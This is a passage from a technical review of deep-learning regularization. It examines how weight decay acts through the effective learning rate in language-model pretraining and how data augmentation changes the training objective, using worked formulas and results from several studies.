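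The final training loss was lower with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 than with λ = 0. The generalization gap was close to zero even without decay, so there was no overfitting for decay to prevent. An L2 penalty in the loss worked as well as decoupled decay, and SGD with momentum showed a similar improvement, so the effect does not depend on the details of AdamW.

They explain it with the effective learning rate, which is η/‖w‖ for Adam-like optimizers. To derive this formula, they use sign SGD as a stand-in for Adam. It moves every weight by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss:

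wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) wₜ − η sign(gₜ)

If we divide by (1 − ηλ)‖wₜ‖, the direction of the weights changes by

η / ((1 − ηλ)‖wₜ‖) × sign(gₜ)

The factor 1 − ηλ is almost exactly 1, which leaves η/‖w‖.

Without decay, the weights grow and the effective learning rate falls faster than it would from the schedule for η alone. The argument strictly requires that the sign of the gradient depend only on the direction of the weights, which isn't guaranteed in an ordinary transformer. But in these runs the gradient was larger when the weights had a smaller norm, much as in a scale-invariant network.

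D'Angelo and colleagues then trained a model without decay, adjusting η so that η/‖w‖ followed the same path as in a run with decay. The two loss curves matched throughout training, for both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3. When they instead matched η/‖w‖², the effective learning rate for SGD, training diverged very early, so the exponent matters. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found the same more generally. Different combinations of learning-rate schedule and norm control gave nearly identical loss curves whenever they produced the same effective learning rate, except for oscillations in the loss when the learning rate and the norm varied rapidly.

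### Why larger steps end at a lower loss

If weight decay raises the effective learning rate, it is not obvious why the benefit should appear only near the end. D'Angelo and colleagues answer with a standard result for SGD at a constant learning rate on linear regression. After t steps, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by at most about

(1 − ημ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ησ²

Here w₀ is the starting point, w* is the optimum, μ is the smallest curvature of the loss, and σ² is now a bound on the variance of the gradient noise. The left-hand term is the bias, the error that remains from the starting point, and the right-hand term is the variance, the error that gradient noise keeps adding.

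Raising the learning rate η shrinks the bias faster but increases the variance. With μ = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1 leaves 0.7% of the initial bias after 500 steps, while a rate of 0.05 leaves 8%. The variance term is twice as large at the higher rate, which may well hide the faster reduction in bias. Lowering η towards zero in both runs then removes the variance, and the run that used the higher rate ends with the smaller error.

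This fits the GPT-2 curves. The runs with decay had a higher loss than the others for much of training, then reached a lower loss as the learning rate fell. After further training from intermediate points with a tiny learning rate, a model that had a higher loss than another could end up with a lower one. Averaging the weights, which also removes noise, helped most at large learning rates.

The formula assumes a linear model trained at a constant learning rate, so it applies to transformers only by analogy. It also implies that a better schedule for η would give the same benefit as weight decay. If so, the measured benefit of decay in an experiment should depend on which learning rates the researchers tried.

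### Stability in low precision

The matched run without decay diverged halfway through training in bfloat16, the number format that language models usually train in, so it needed float32. The two formats have the same range, but bfloat16 has only 7 bits for the fraction, while float32 has 23.

D'Angelo and colleagues saw the same failure with ordinary schedules when they lengthened the text passages from 256 to 1,024 tokens. At η = 0.001 without weight decay, the loss spiked late in training for all three random seeds, and the models never recovered, despite gradient clipping. The same runs were stable in float32. Lowering η to 0.0006 also prevented the spikes but slowed learning. The best result came from η = 0.001 with weight decay.

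Loss of numerical precision is a likely cause. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that removing weight decay consistently increased the norm of their models' weights, and large weights can produce large logits. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers. Logits of 200.6 and 201.4 both become 201, so two tokens whose probabilities should differ by a factor of 2.2 become equally likely.

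This benefit is separate from the effective learning rate, since a run can diverge even with the right effective rate. It is still an effect on the training dynamics, because it concerns whether training diverges, not which solution the objective prefers.

### Studies that disagree

Three studies from 2025 give different answers on whether single-pass training needs weight decay. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared 11 optimizers over about 2,900 training runs. *AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that gives each weight matrix its own decay coefficient λ. Ni and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without decay on both new and repeated text. Run length can be measured in training tokens per parameter, and about 20 is a common rule of thumb for the best use of a fixed computing budget.

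| Study | Model size | Tokens per parameter | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo and colleagues | 124M | 26 | Lower final loss at λ = 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124M | 8 to 135 | λ = 0.5 best in shorter runs, 0.1 in the longest; λ = 0 clearly worse |
| He and colleagues | 60M to 1B | 9 to 17 | Lower loss at every model size |
| Ni and colleagues, new text | 1B | 96 | No benefit; faster convergence without it |
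| Ni and colleagues, 1B tokens repeated 96 times | 1B | 96 | Removing it severely harms ordinary models |

In the benchmark, AdamW with λ = 0.5 beat AdamW with the usual λ = 0.1 at every run length except the longest. Two simpler optimizers, Signum and Lion, also beat the AdamW baseline in the shorter runs with λ = 0.5. So strong decay stops helping in long runs, but for most optimizers the gap between λ = 0.1 and no decay grew with the length of training.

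Semenov and colleagues also compared two versions of Muon, an optimizer that sets all singular values of a weight matrix's running-average gradient to 1 so that no direction dominates the step. The original version does not decay the main weight matrices. A later version, which decays all weights, did much better on models with 124, 210 and 720 million parameters. Semenov and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to decay, though the later version also scales its steps differently.

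He and colleagues report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so lower is better. These are their results with AdamW on new text:

| Model | No decay | Uniform, λ = 0.01 | Uniform, λ = 0.1 | Separate λ for each matrix (0.1 on average scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 32.73 | 32.66 | 31.95 | 31.20 |
| 135M | 24.39 | 24.28 | 23.32 | 22.66 |

Uniform decay at λ = 0.1 reduced the loss by 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.04 for the larger. The best value was the strongest one tested, so the optimum for these short runs may be higher. The main experiments used Adam with coefficients around 0.00001, where decay lowered the loss by 0.03 to 0.11.

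The method of He and colleagues looks at the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each weight matrix W. It applies less decay where a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, as in the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, and it updates the amount of decay for each matrix every 500 steps. For the 60M model, switching from uniform decay to this method lowered perplexity almost as much as adding uniform decay had. He and colleagues attribute the gain to more even eigenvalue distributions. But a separate λ for each matrix also gives each matrix its own effective learning rate, which might be the real source of the gain.

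### How long the weights remember an update

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how long each run was relative to the time that weight decay needs to act. *Power Lines* (2025) makes this precise with an observation from earlier work. If u is the step that AdamW would take before multiplying by η, its update can be written as

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) wₜ + ηλ (−uₜ/λ)

The weights are therefore a moving average of past updates, scaled by 1/λ. An update from k steps ago has its contribution multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵏ, so the weights forget it after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. A run over D tokens with B tokens per batch has D/B steps. The fraction of the run that the weights remember is

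τ = B / (ηλD)

Without decay, the weights keep every update, including the poor ones from early in training. Too much decay leaves only the last few updates, which average out less noise.

*Power Lines* proposes that the best τ follows a power law in the number of tokens per parameter, c × (tokens per parameter)ᵐ. The constants c and m come from a fit to training runs. The best weight decay is then

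λ = B / (ηDτ)

The best τ falls in longer runs, because a model with a lot of data per parameter doesn't need to average over as large a fraction of it. A lower τ raises the best λ, but D also grows, which lowers it. If the model, batch size and learning rate stay the same, the best λ is proportional to (tokens per parameter)^(−1−m), which falls with run length as long as m is between −1 and 0.

The benchmark results fit this well. The runs used 131,000 tokens per batch and lasted between 8,000 and 128,000 steps. At η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 gives a memory of 10,000 steps, which is longer than the shortest run, so decay hardly has time to act there. Raising λ to 0.5 shortens the memory to 2,000 steps, a quarter of that run. In the longest run, the memory is 8% of training at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.5 it is 1.6%, which is probably too short. These figures use the peak learning rate, and the true memory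 lengthens as η falls.

The same arithmetic may explain why Ni and colleagues saw no benefit on new text. Their learning-rate search slightly favoured a peak of 0.0001. At that rate, λ = 0.1 gives a memory of 100,000 steps, ten times as long as at 0.001, so decay would have been weak. The bias-variance account also predicts faster convergence without decay in the early and middle parts of training, but it predicts that runs with decay should catch up at the end.

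Their experiment with repeated text tests a different regime, in which a model with one billion weights saw the same one billion tokens 96 times. That is few enough tokens for the model to memorize. Removing decay made both validation loss and benchmark scores much worse, much as we would expect from image classifiers. The comparison doesn't show whether decay helped through the penalty or through the training dynamics.

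Ni and colleagues also trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. These models tolerated the repetition without weight decay, although decay still improved their final results. Each repetition uses a different random mask, which acts as built-in data augmentation.

### Fixing the norm instead of decaying it

If weight decay helps pretraining by controlling the size of the steps, an optimizer should be able to control step size directly, without the decay. Hyperball does this by keeping each weight matrix and each update at a constant norm. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* tested it on language models, applying it to the main weight matrices and using Adam for the embeddings (the table of vectors that represent tokens).

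To reach the same loss at 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed about 1.1 times as many tokens as Muon with weight decay and 1.2 to 1.3 times as many as Muon with Hyperball. The advantage of Muon with Hyperball grew in longer runs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained using Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below its AdamW baseline, but that comparison changed the optimizer as well as adding Hyperball, and the researchers chose the settings of both runs by hand.

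On a public benchmark that counts the steps needed to reach a loss of about 3.28, Hyperball cut the number of steps for Adam from 5,625 to 4,875. Muon with Hyperball took 3,325 steps, the same as a tuned version with weight decay.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that decay helps by limiting the functions a model can represent, because a fixed norm doesn't limit them when an adjustable scale in the normalization layer can make up for it. The step-size account predicts that replacing decay with a fixed norm should work.

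It also predicts that the remaining differences between the two methods should disappear once their effective learning rates match. Hyperball typically starts out behind Muon with weight decay and overtakes it late in training. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* recorded how far one optimizer turned the weights at each step, then chose the other optimizer's learning rate to produce the same turn. With this change, each optimizer largely reproduced the other's loss curve. The component of the update that lengthens or shortens the weights had little direct effect on how far a step turned them, so removing it could not explain Hyperball's late advantage. All these experiments used Muon variants and judged them mainly by validation loss.

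Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, proved a stronger result for scale-invariant networks. Hyperball follows exactly the same sequence of weight directions as an ordinary optimizer with decay if it uses the learning rate

η‖u‖ / ((1 − ηλ) s)

where u is the ordinary update and s is the norm that the weights would have had in the ordinary run. Hyperball can calculate s as it goes, and it also has to rescale its gradients by R/s, where R is its fixed norm, so that momentum accumulates in the same way.

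They extended the method to a network that is not scale-invariant, and the loss again matched, to within 0.000005 in one case. But the extended method calculates gradients at weights rescaled to length s. This restores the information that fixing the norm had removed, so the match follows almost by construction and doesn't show that the norm is irrelevant in ordinary networks.

In their comparison of schedules, Muon and Hyperball both reached a loss of 3.238 when the learning rate ended at 10% of its peak. But Muon's *effective* learning rate had fallen to 4.7% of its peak on average, as we would expect if its weights had roughly doubled in length since the peak. When Hyperball's learning rate also ended at 4.7%, its loss dropped to 3.221. Muon with weight decay also reached 3.221 when given the same effective schedule. Hyperball's advantage in this test therefore came from its schedule.

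A constant λ is probably not the best way to shape this schedule. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) compared several patterns on models of 162 and 405 million parameters. For the larger model, the final loss was 3.0537 without decay and 3.0462 with the best constant λ. Applying λ = 0.3 during only the first 10% of training gave 3.0287, and reducing λ linearly from 0.3 to zero over the first 20% gave 3.0257. The last two runs had no penalty for most of training, so the penalty's effect on the final objective cannot explain their gain.

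### Carrying the learning rate over to larger models

Control of the step size also matters when developers choose a learning rate. Searching for the best η on a very large model takes a lot of compute, so they prefer to find it on a small model and reuse it. A popular method called μP scales each layer's learning rate with its width, so that a step changes the layer's output by about the same relative amount at any width. The scaling rule depends on a prediction of how well the weights and their updates line up with the layer's inputs as the width grows.

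*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* reports that the assumptions behind μP hold only briefly at the start of language model training. After that, weight decay is mainly what keeps relative changes similar across widths, because it brings the relative size of the weight updates to a level set by η and λ. Expecting similar relative changes to lead to the same best learning rate is still only a heuristic.

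The Hyperball experiments support this view. Since Hyperball fixes the relative size of each update, its best learning rate should hardly depend on model size. In networks with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, 3 with AdamW and 4 with Muon plus weight decay. Hyperball's best learning rate also varied by a factor of about 1.4 across widths from 128 to 2,048.

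### What pretraining loss misses

The evidence so far for the step-size account comes almost entirely from loss curves. But before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for particular tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) asked whether the best λ for pretraining is also the best for the fine-tuned model. They call a model's ability to learn from fine-tuning its plasticity.

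They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned each on twelve tasks. Six of the tasks required step-by-step reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one was about safety. Within each group of models, only λ differed between pretraining runs.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ for reasoning after fine-tuning |
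|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 type, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 type, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 type, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 type, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 type, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The middle column agrees with the benchmark and *Power Lines*, since the best λ for pretraining loss was well above the default of 0.1 in short runs and fell to 0.1 in the long one. The best λ after fine-tuning was never lower than the best λ for pretraining loss and was usually higher.

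The long run shows the conflict most clearly. Validation loss after pretraining, the usual standard, was 2.6088 at λ = 0.1, 2.6208 at λ = 0.3 and a much worse 2.7064 at λ = 1. After fine-tuning, however, both models with stronger decay solved noticeably more reasoning problems than the one with λ = 0.1. The benefit has limits, as very strong decay (λ = 10) substantially worsened pretraining. Han and colleagues also caution that in much larger models or longer runs, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than extra plasticity.

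They looked for differences inside the models that might explain the effect:

- **Clearer representations.** They trained simple linear classifiers to read the sentiment or topic of a text from the model's internal signals. These classifiers were generally more accurate at every layer when λ was higher, and their accuracy correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning.
- **Lower rank.** With λ = 1, the effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others, was about half as large. At the default of 0.1, it was nearly full.
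- **Less overfitting.** The gap between validation loss and the finished model's loss on its training data shrank steadily as λ increased. Some overfitting therefore occurs even in a single pass.

The landscape account would predict the change in rank. For a fixed product AB of two matrices, the smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is the sum of the singular values of AB. An L2 penalty on A and B therefore penalizes this sum, which pushes many of the singular values towards zero. AdamW's decoupled decay is not exactly an L2 penalty, so the argument is only a guide to what happens in these models.

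These findings do not contradict the loss-matching experiments, but they limit what we can conclude from them. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* restricts its conclusions to the loss because models with matching loss curves can still differ in their representations or downstream performance.

The step size could still explain plasticity in a different way. A model pretrained with stronger decay has smaller weights, so fine-tuning at a given η changes them by a larger proportion. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) found an effect of this kind in OLMo 2, a language model with public checkpoints, whose embedding table was exempt from weight decay and had weights that kept growing. When the researchers replaced the table and trained a new one at a fixed learning rate, later checkpoints had a higher loss after the same amount of training.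 Part of this delay arose because a fixed learning rate is a smaller relative step for a table with larger weights.

Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size of fine-tuning, and models pretrained with stronger decay still did better. Too small a step in fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. A higher effective learning rate during pretraining may also produce representations that are easier to adapt. One could test this by pretraining a model without decay on a schedule that copies the effective learning rate of a run with λ = 1, then fine-tuning both. If the effective learning rate in pretraining is the whole explanation, the two should adapt equally well.

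## Data augmentation as a change in the training objective

Data augmentation trains a network on the loss averaged over all transformed copies of each example. According to the landscape account, this helps because the minima of the averaged loss generalize better than those of the original loss.

Averaging the loss over augmented copies of each image leaves an overparameterized network with fewer perfect fits. Cross-entropy is never negative, so its average can be close to zero only if it is close to zero on almost every copy. Weights that classify a photograph correctly and its mirror image wrongly can minimize the original loss but not the averaged one. This doesn't explain which of the remaining fits training will find, or why they should do better on new images. In simpler models, we can calculate the effect of averaging exactly.

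### Noise on the inputs of a linear model

Suppose we train a linear regression and add fresh Gaussian noise e to the input x each time we use it. The noise has variance σ² in every coordinate, and the label y stays the same. If r = y − w·x is the error on the clean input, the squared error on the noisy copy is

(r − w·e)² = r² − 2r(w·e) + (w·e)²

The middle term averages to zero because the noise is symmetric around zero. In the last term, w·e is a sum of independent terms wⱼeⱼ with variances wⱼ²σ², so its square averages to σ²‖w‖². This gives

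average of (y − w·(x + e))² = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖²

This is ridge regression. Halving both sides gives the usual form of the L2 penalty, with the noise variance σ² as the weight decay coefficient λ. The result is exact for any amount of noise.

For example, w = 2 perfectly fits a single training point with x = 1 and y = 2. If the noise added to x is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the predictions are 3 and 1. Both miss by 1, so the average loss is 1, which equals 0.25 × 2². The weight that minimizes the average loss is 1.6.

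Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.01, the value in the earlier ridge example. In that example's weak direction, the noise is about three times as large as the variation in the data, so the regression can hardly use that direction.

### Small noise in a nonlinear network

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this to nonlinear networks, for noise small enough that we can ignore all but the first terms of a Taylor expansion. For a network with output f(x), the average squared error on noisy copies is then approximately

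(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) Δf(x)

Here ∇f is the derivative of the output with respect to the *input*, and Δf is the sum of its second derivatives. (Bishop's formula gives the last term half this weight, but that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

The last term can be negative without limit, so it isn't safe to minimize the expression directly. Bishop showed that we can drop this term because, at the minimum, f(x) is within about σ² of the average label for that input, so the positive and negative errors nearly cancel. This leaves a penalty on ‖∇f(x)‖², which favours functions that change slowly around the training inputs. In a linear model, ∇f is w, so this is the ridge penalty. The gradient penalty differs from the Jacobian norm, which measures sensitivity to the weights rather than to the inputs.

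For cross-entropy with two classes, the penalty also depends on the network's confidence. If p is its probability for one class and a is the corresponding logit, the penalty is

(σ²/2) p(1 − p) ‖∇a(x)‖²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so for the same logit slope, the penalty is about 25 times weaker when the network is that confident.

Bishop also described a way to get the same weights without noise or a penalty during training. We train on the clean data, then shift the weights by −σ²H⁻¹ times the gradient of the penalty, where H is the Hessian of the clean loss. If this works, noise helps only by changing the objective. But the shift requires H to have an inverse, which it lacks in an overparameterized network because the clean loss has zero curvature in many directions at a perfect fit.

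The equivalence also assumes a very large training set and a network flexible enough to reach the best possible function. Typical image augmentations are not small; for example, a random crop that shifts a photograph by several pixels changes nearly every input value.

### Averaging features and penalizing their variance

Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, analysed transformations other than noise. They studied kernel classifiers, which compute a fixed set of features φ(x) from each input and train only the weights w of a linear model on top. Let t be a random transformed copy of the training input xᵢ, and let ψ(xᵢ) be the average of φ(t) over all copies. A second-order expansion of the averaged loss around ψ(xᵢ) gives

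(1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ(w·ψ(xᵢ)) + ½ ℓ″(w·ψ(xᵢ)) Var(w·φ(t)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the averaged features. Training on it amounts to replacing the similarity between two images with the average similarity over all pairs of their transformed copies. The second term penalizes the variance of the model's output across the copies of one image. The factor ℓ″ is the curvature of the loss. For logistic loss it is again p(1 − p), which does not depend on the label, so the penalty depends only on the inputs and the weights.

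A toy image with two pixels shows what each term does. Suppose the left pixel is bright, so φ = (1, 0), and the augmentation is a left-right flip, which gives (0, 1). The averaged features are (½, ½). With weights (a, b), the output is a on the original and b on the mirrored copy. If the target is y, the average squared error is

½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² = ((a + b)/2 − y)² + (a − b)²/4

The first term on the right depends only on the sum of the weights. For y = 1, it is zero for both (2, 0) and (1, 1). The variance term is 1 for (2, 0) and 0 for (1, 1), so minimizing the objective selects the symmetric weights. The variance term penalizes only the difference between the weights, whereas weight decay shrinks them towards zero.

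Dao and colleagues tested the approximation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, using rotations, crops and blurring. They trained models on the true augmented loss and on the approximate versions, then compared the objective values and the models' predictions. The second-order version was closer to the true objective than feature averaging alone. On MNIST, combining feature averaging with the variance penalty reduced the disagreement in test predictions by a factor of 6 to 9, compared with adding only the variance penalty to the original loss.

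Another of their experiments bears more directly on the landscape account. They trained kernel classifiers on features averaged over rotations of up to 15 degrees, which removes the random copies from training. Test accuracy, in percent, was nearly the same as with ordinary augmentation:

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.1 | 39.4 |
| Random rotated copies | 97.6 | 45.3 |
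| Averaged features | 97.6 | 45.2 |

For these models, the change in the objective accounts for almost all of the gain, and the randomness of the copies adds no visible improvement. But the test images were also randomly rotated, so the gain partly reflects how well the model handles rotation and may be smaller on upright images.

### How augmentation changes the spectrum of the data

The variance penalty can help or harm, depending on which directions it suppresses. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, worked this out for linear models with the squared loss. If the copies of each input average out to the input itself, the averaged loss is the original loss plus

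wᵀCw

where C is the covariance of the copies around their original, averaged over the training set. Gaussian noise gives C = σ²I, which is ridge regression again. The equivalence also runs in the other direction, since Gaussian noise with a suitable covariance can produce any penalty of this form.

Rescaling the inputs by C^(−1/2) turns the problem into ordinary ridge regression on data with a different spectrum (the variances along its main directions). Augmentation therefore adds a ridge penalty and changes which directions count as strong or weak.

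Random masking sets each input to zero with probability β and scales up the rest so that the average is unchanged. A masked input varies in proportion to its own size, so C is β/(1 − β) times the variance of each input. After rescaling, every direction has the same variance. Pepper noise replaces the masked inputs with random noise of variance σ² and falls between masking and plain noise. For uncorrelated inputs and plenty of data, each method keeps the following share of a coefficient:

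| Augmentation | Strong direction (variance 1) | Weak direction (variance 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ² = 0.01 | 99% | 9% |
| Random masking, β = 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| Pepper noise, β = 0.1, σ² = 0.01 | 90% | 43% |

Masking shrinks everything equally, so it does little to suppress the weak directions, where estimates are noisiest.

When there are more input features than training examples, equalizing the variance of the directions can seriously harm regression with a small penalty. Such a regression spreads its coefficients over all the directions that could explain the labels, favouring those with high variance. This works well if the true signal lies in a few high-variance directions. If all directions have the same variance, the fit recovers on average only a fraction n/p of the true coefficients, where n is the number of examples and p the number of features. With 1,000 examples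 and 10,000 features, that is 10%.

Classification is much more forgiving because only the sign of the output matters. For Gaussian inputs and a signal that lies in one direction, Lin and colleagues express the error rate as

½ − (1/π) arctan(S/N)

S is the size of the true signal that remains in the predictor, and N is the size of the spurious part. Suppose augmentation reduces S to 0.1 of its correct value and N to 0.01. The predictor then misclassifies only about 3% of inputs, although if used for regression, it would leave 81% of the signal's variance unexplained.

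They conclude that augmentation can easily harm overparameterized regression, while in classification the reduction in N often outweighs the loss of signal. In their experiments, masking and cutout, which blanks out a run of neighbouring inputs, worked about equally well over a wide range of strengths. Results differed considerably depending on whether the augmented copies were made once in advance or drawn fresh at every step, which is the case the formula for wᵀCw describes.

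### When the transformations preserve the data distribution

None of this requires the copies to look like real data. If they do, there is a further argument for augmentation, which makes two assumptions. The first is that the transformations form a group, meaning that we can undo each one with another in the set, and combining any two gives a transformation in the set. The second is that transforming a random example leaves the distribution of examples unchanged. Left-right flips of ordinary photographs come close to meeting the second assumption, because a cat is about as likely to face left as right.

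Chen and colleagues, whose group-theoretic framework also connects SGD on random copies to the averaged objective, proved that augmentation reduces variance in this case. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) restates the result for the loss at any fixed weights. The variance of the loss from one example to the next has two parts:

variance of ℓ(x) = variance between groups of copies + average variance within a group

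Averaging over the copies removes the second part. It does not change the expected loss, because every copy is as likely to occur as the original.

Suppose we pair each left-facing image of an animal with its mirror image, and a classifier's loss is always 0.2 above the pair's average on the left-facing image and 0.2 below it on the mirror image. The variance within each pair is then 0.04. If the pair averages have a variance of 0.12 across animals, the total variance is 0.16. Averaging the loss over each pair reduces the variance to 0.12, which improves the estimate of the average loss as much as making the training set a third larger. If the classifier already treats both versions alike, there is no variance within pairs, so augmentation makes no difference to this estimate.

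A more precise estimate of the loss at fixed weights does not guarantee that the weights minimizing that estimate will generalize better. Chen and colleagues therefore also analysed trained models, including linear regression and certain two-layer networks. Lin and colleagues point out that this analysis applies mainly to models that are underparameterized or have an explicit penalty. In later theoretical results, building an invariance into kernel models that fit the training data perfectly can either help or hurt generalization.

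The assumption about the distribution also fails for many standard augmentations. For example, no camera produces photographs with a blank square in the middle.

### Two theories from 2026

In *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026) dropped the assumption that augmentation preserves the distribution, so the transformations may distort the inputs heavily and may also change the labels. They studied a network in which training changes only the last layer and the other layers stay frozen or random. They derived a formula for the test error that becomes exact as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion.

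In the simplest case, the features are the correct ones and the augmentation changes neither the labels nor the average features. If a fraction α of the loss comes from augmented copies, the effective penalty is

wᵀ(αΛ + λI)w

where Λ is the average covariance of the features across copies and λ is the ordinary ridge coefficient. Augmentation beats plain ridge regression when Λ is large in directions that carry no signal and small in those that do. The flip in the two-pixel example satisfies this if the true function is symmetric, because the penalty then costs nothing. If the label depends on which way an object faces, the penalty suppresses the signal itself.

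Their error bound for the formula is proportional to 1/(λ^4.5 √n). At λ = 0.01, 1/λ^4.5 is a billion, so the bound is useful only with about 10¹⁸ examples or more. The formula was far more accurate than this in simulations, where it closely matched the measured error with 700 random features and λ between 0.01 and 1.

In those simulations, augmentation lowered the test error at every value of λ in that range, so tuning the ridge coefficient could not have matched this gain. Augmentation reduced the variance of the predictions and hardly raised their bias unless the augmentation was unrealistically strong. Morisset and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the model's features and the true ones, because a model that is already biased loses little from a little more bias.

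They also trained models to fill in the missing centre of handwritten digits from the 759 surrounding pixels. Augmentation helped when there were few training images per feature, again mainly by reducing variance. This comparison is weaker because it used only one ridge coefficient, 0.001. In the version that works directly on pixels, noise with standard deviation 0.25 in 75% of the loss is equivalent to adding 0.047 to that coefficient, so a larger coefficient would have given exactly the same gain.

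Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, took a more general approach that does not depend on the model or the training algorithm. They bound the difference between the test loss and the loss on augmented training data by the sum of three terms:

- **Distribution shift** measures how far the augmented data differ from the real data.
- **Dependence on the training data** measures how much information the trained weights contain about the original examples. Less information means less overfitting.
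- **Sensitivity to the augmentations** measures how much the weights depend on which random transformations training happened to use.

Bouyahia and colleagues relate these terms to the group diameter, which is the largest average distance that the transformations move any input. Small transformations keep the shift small but do little to reduce the dependence on individual examples, while large ones do the opposite. They therefore argue that moderate augmentation should work best.

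Their worked example does not show such an optimum, because the total bound grows with the noise and is smallest with none. The task is to estimate the mean of Gaussian data from copies with added noise. With 1,000 examples and no other randomness in training, the dependence term is about 0.032 in the units of the bound, with or without augmentation. Adding noise with a tenth of the data's variance raises the shift term from 0 to 0.066. This is reasonable for estimating a mean, where noise can only hurt, so the example doesn't show the benefits of augmentation.

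Augmented copies are usually harder to fit than the originals, so augmentation can shrink the gap between training and test loss by raising the training loss, without lowering the test loss.

### What changes when the network learns its features

The results for linear and kernel models cannot distinguish the landscape account from the dynamics account. As in ridge regression, the averaged loss is convex, and with a penalty in every direction the solution can depend only on the objective. The theories describe which solutions have lower loss under the new objective, but they assume the landscape account without testing it. The bound of Bouyahia and colleagues covers deep networks, but it does not separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the training path.

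A kernel classifier has fixed features, so it can reduce the variance penalty only by changing the weights w on top of them. A deep network can also change the features until all copies of an image produce nearly the same ones. The penalty then nearly vanishes, whatever the weights in the last layer are.

Dao and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on averaged features alone. It behaved almost like a network trained without augmentation, so they suggested that the variance penalty may matter more when features are learned.

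They also passed all rotated copies of an image through the first few layers of LeNet, averaged the results and passed the average through the remaining layers. In one case this cut computation by 30% and kept 92% of the accuracy gain from augmentation. Averaging before the first layer could remove almost the entire gain, because the average of many rotated digits is a blurred digit, so the early layers are never trained on the variation they would have to learn to ignore.

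## Data augmentation as extra data and as a source of invariance

Outside theoretical work, people usually say that augmentation helps either because the altered copies act as extra training data or because they teach the network to ignore changes that don't matter, such as which way a cat is facing. Researchers have tested the first idea by measuring how many real images an augmentation can replace, and the second by building the invariance into the network and training it without the augmentation.

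### How many real images an augmentation is worth

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but about four times as many images. Every run took 60,000 steps, so larger subsets did not get more training. Accuracy followed a power law in the number of images x:

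f(x) = a x^(−c) + b

When a is negative and c is positive, accuracy climbs towards a ceiling b. They fitted one curve, f_ref, to networks trained without augmentation, and another, f_aug, for each augmentation. The value of an augmentation is the number of additional real images that would give the same accuracy without it:

f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x

The exchange rate is the number of extra real images that an augmentation is worth. Combining flips and crops with TrivialAug, which applies one randomly chosen distortion from a list of 14, gave the highest peak exchange rate. With 50,000 real images, this policy was worth about 100,000 more, but its value fell quickly as the dataset grew. Flips alone were worth less at first but kept helping up to about 350,000 images. That figure is an extrapolation, since the dataset had only about 194,000 training images.

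Geiping and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between variety and realism. TrivialAug produces many different images, but some look unlike anything in the test set, and once there are enough real photographs, the harm from distortion outweighs the benefit of variety. Mirrored photographs, by contrast, nearly always look realistic.

The value of an altered copy depends on the alteration. Training on 48,000 images together with their mirror images worked as well as training on 1.89 times as many real images, so each mirrored photograph was worth almost 0.9 of a new one. Random crops, which put each image in one of 81 positions, worked only as well as 2.59 times the original data, so the 80 shifted versions of a photograph together added about as much as 1.6 new photographs.

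The value of an augmentation also depends on the test images. Besides CINIC-10, the networks were tested on CIFAR-10, whose images went through slightly different processing, and on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with corruptions such as blur. In this table, a value of 2 means that augmenting 48,000 images was as good as doubling their number, and a value below 1 means that augmentation did harm:

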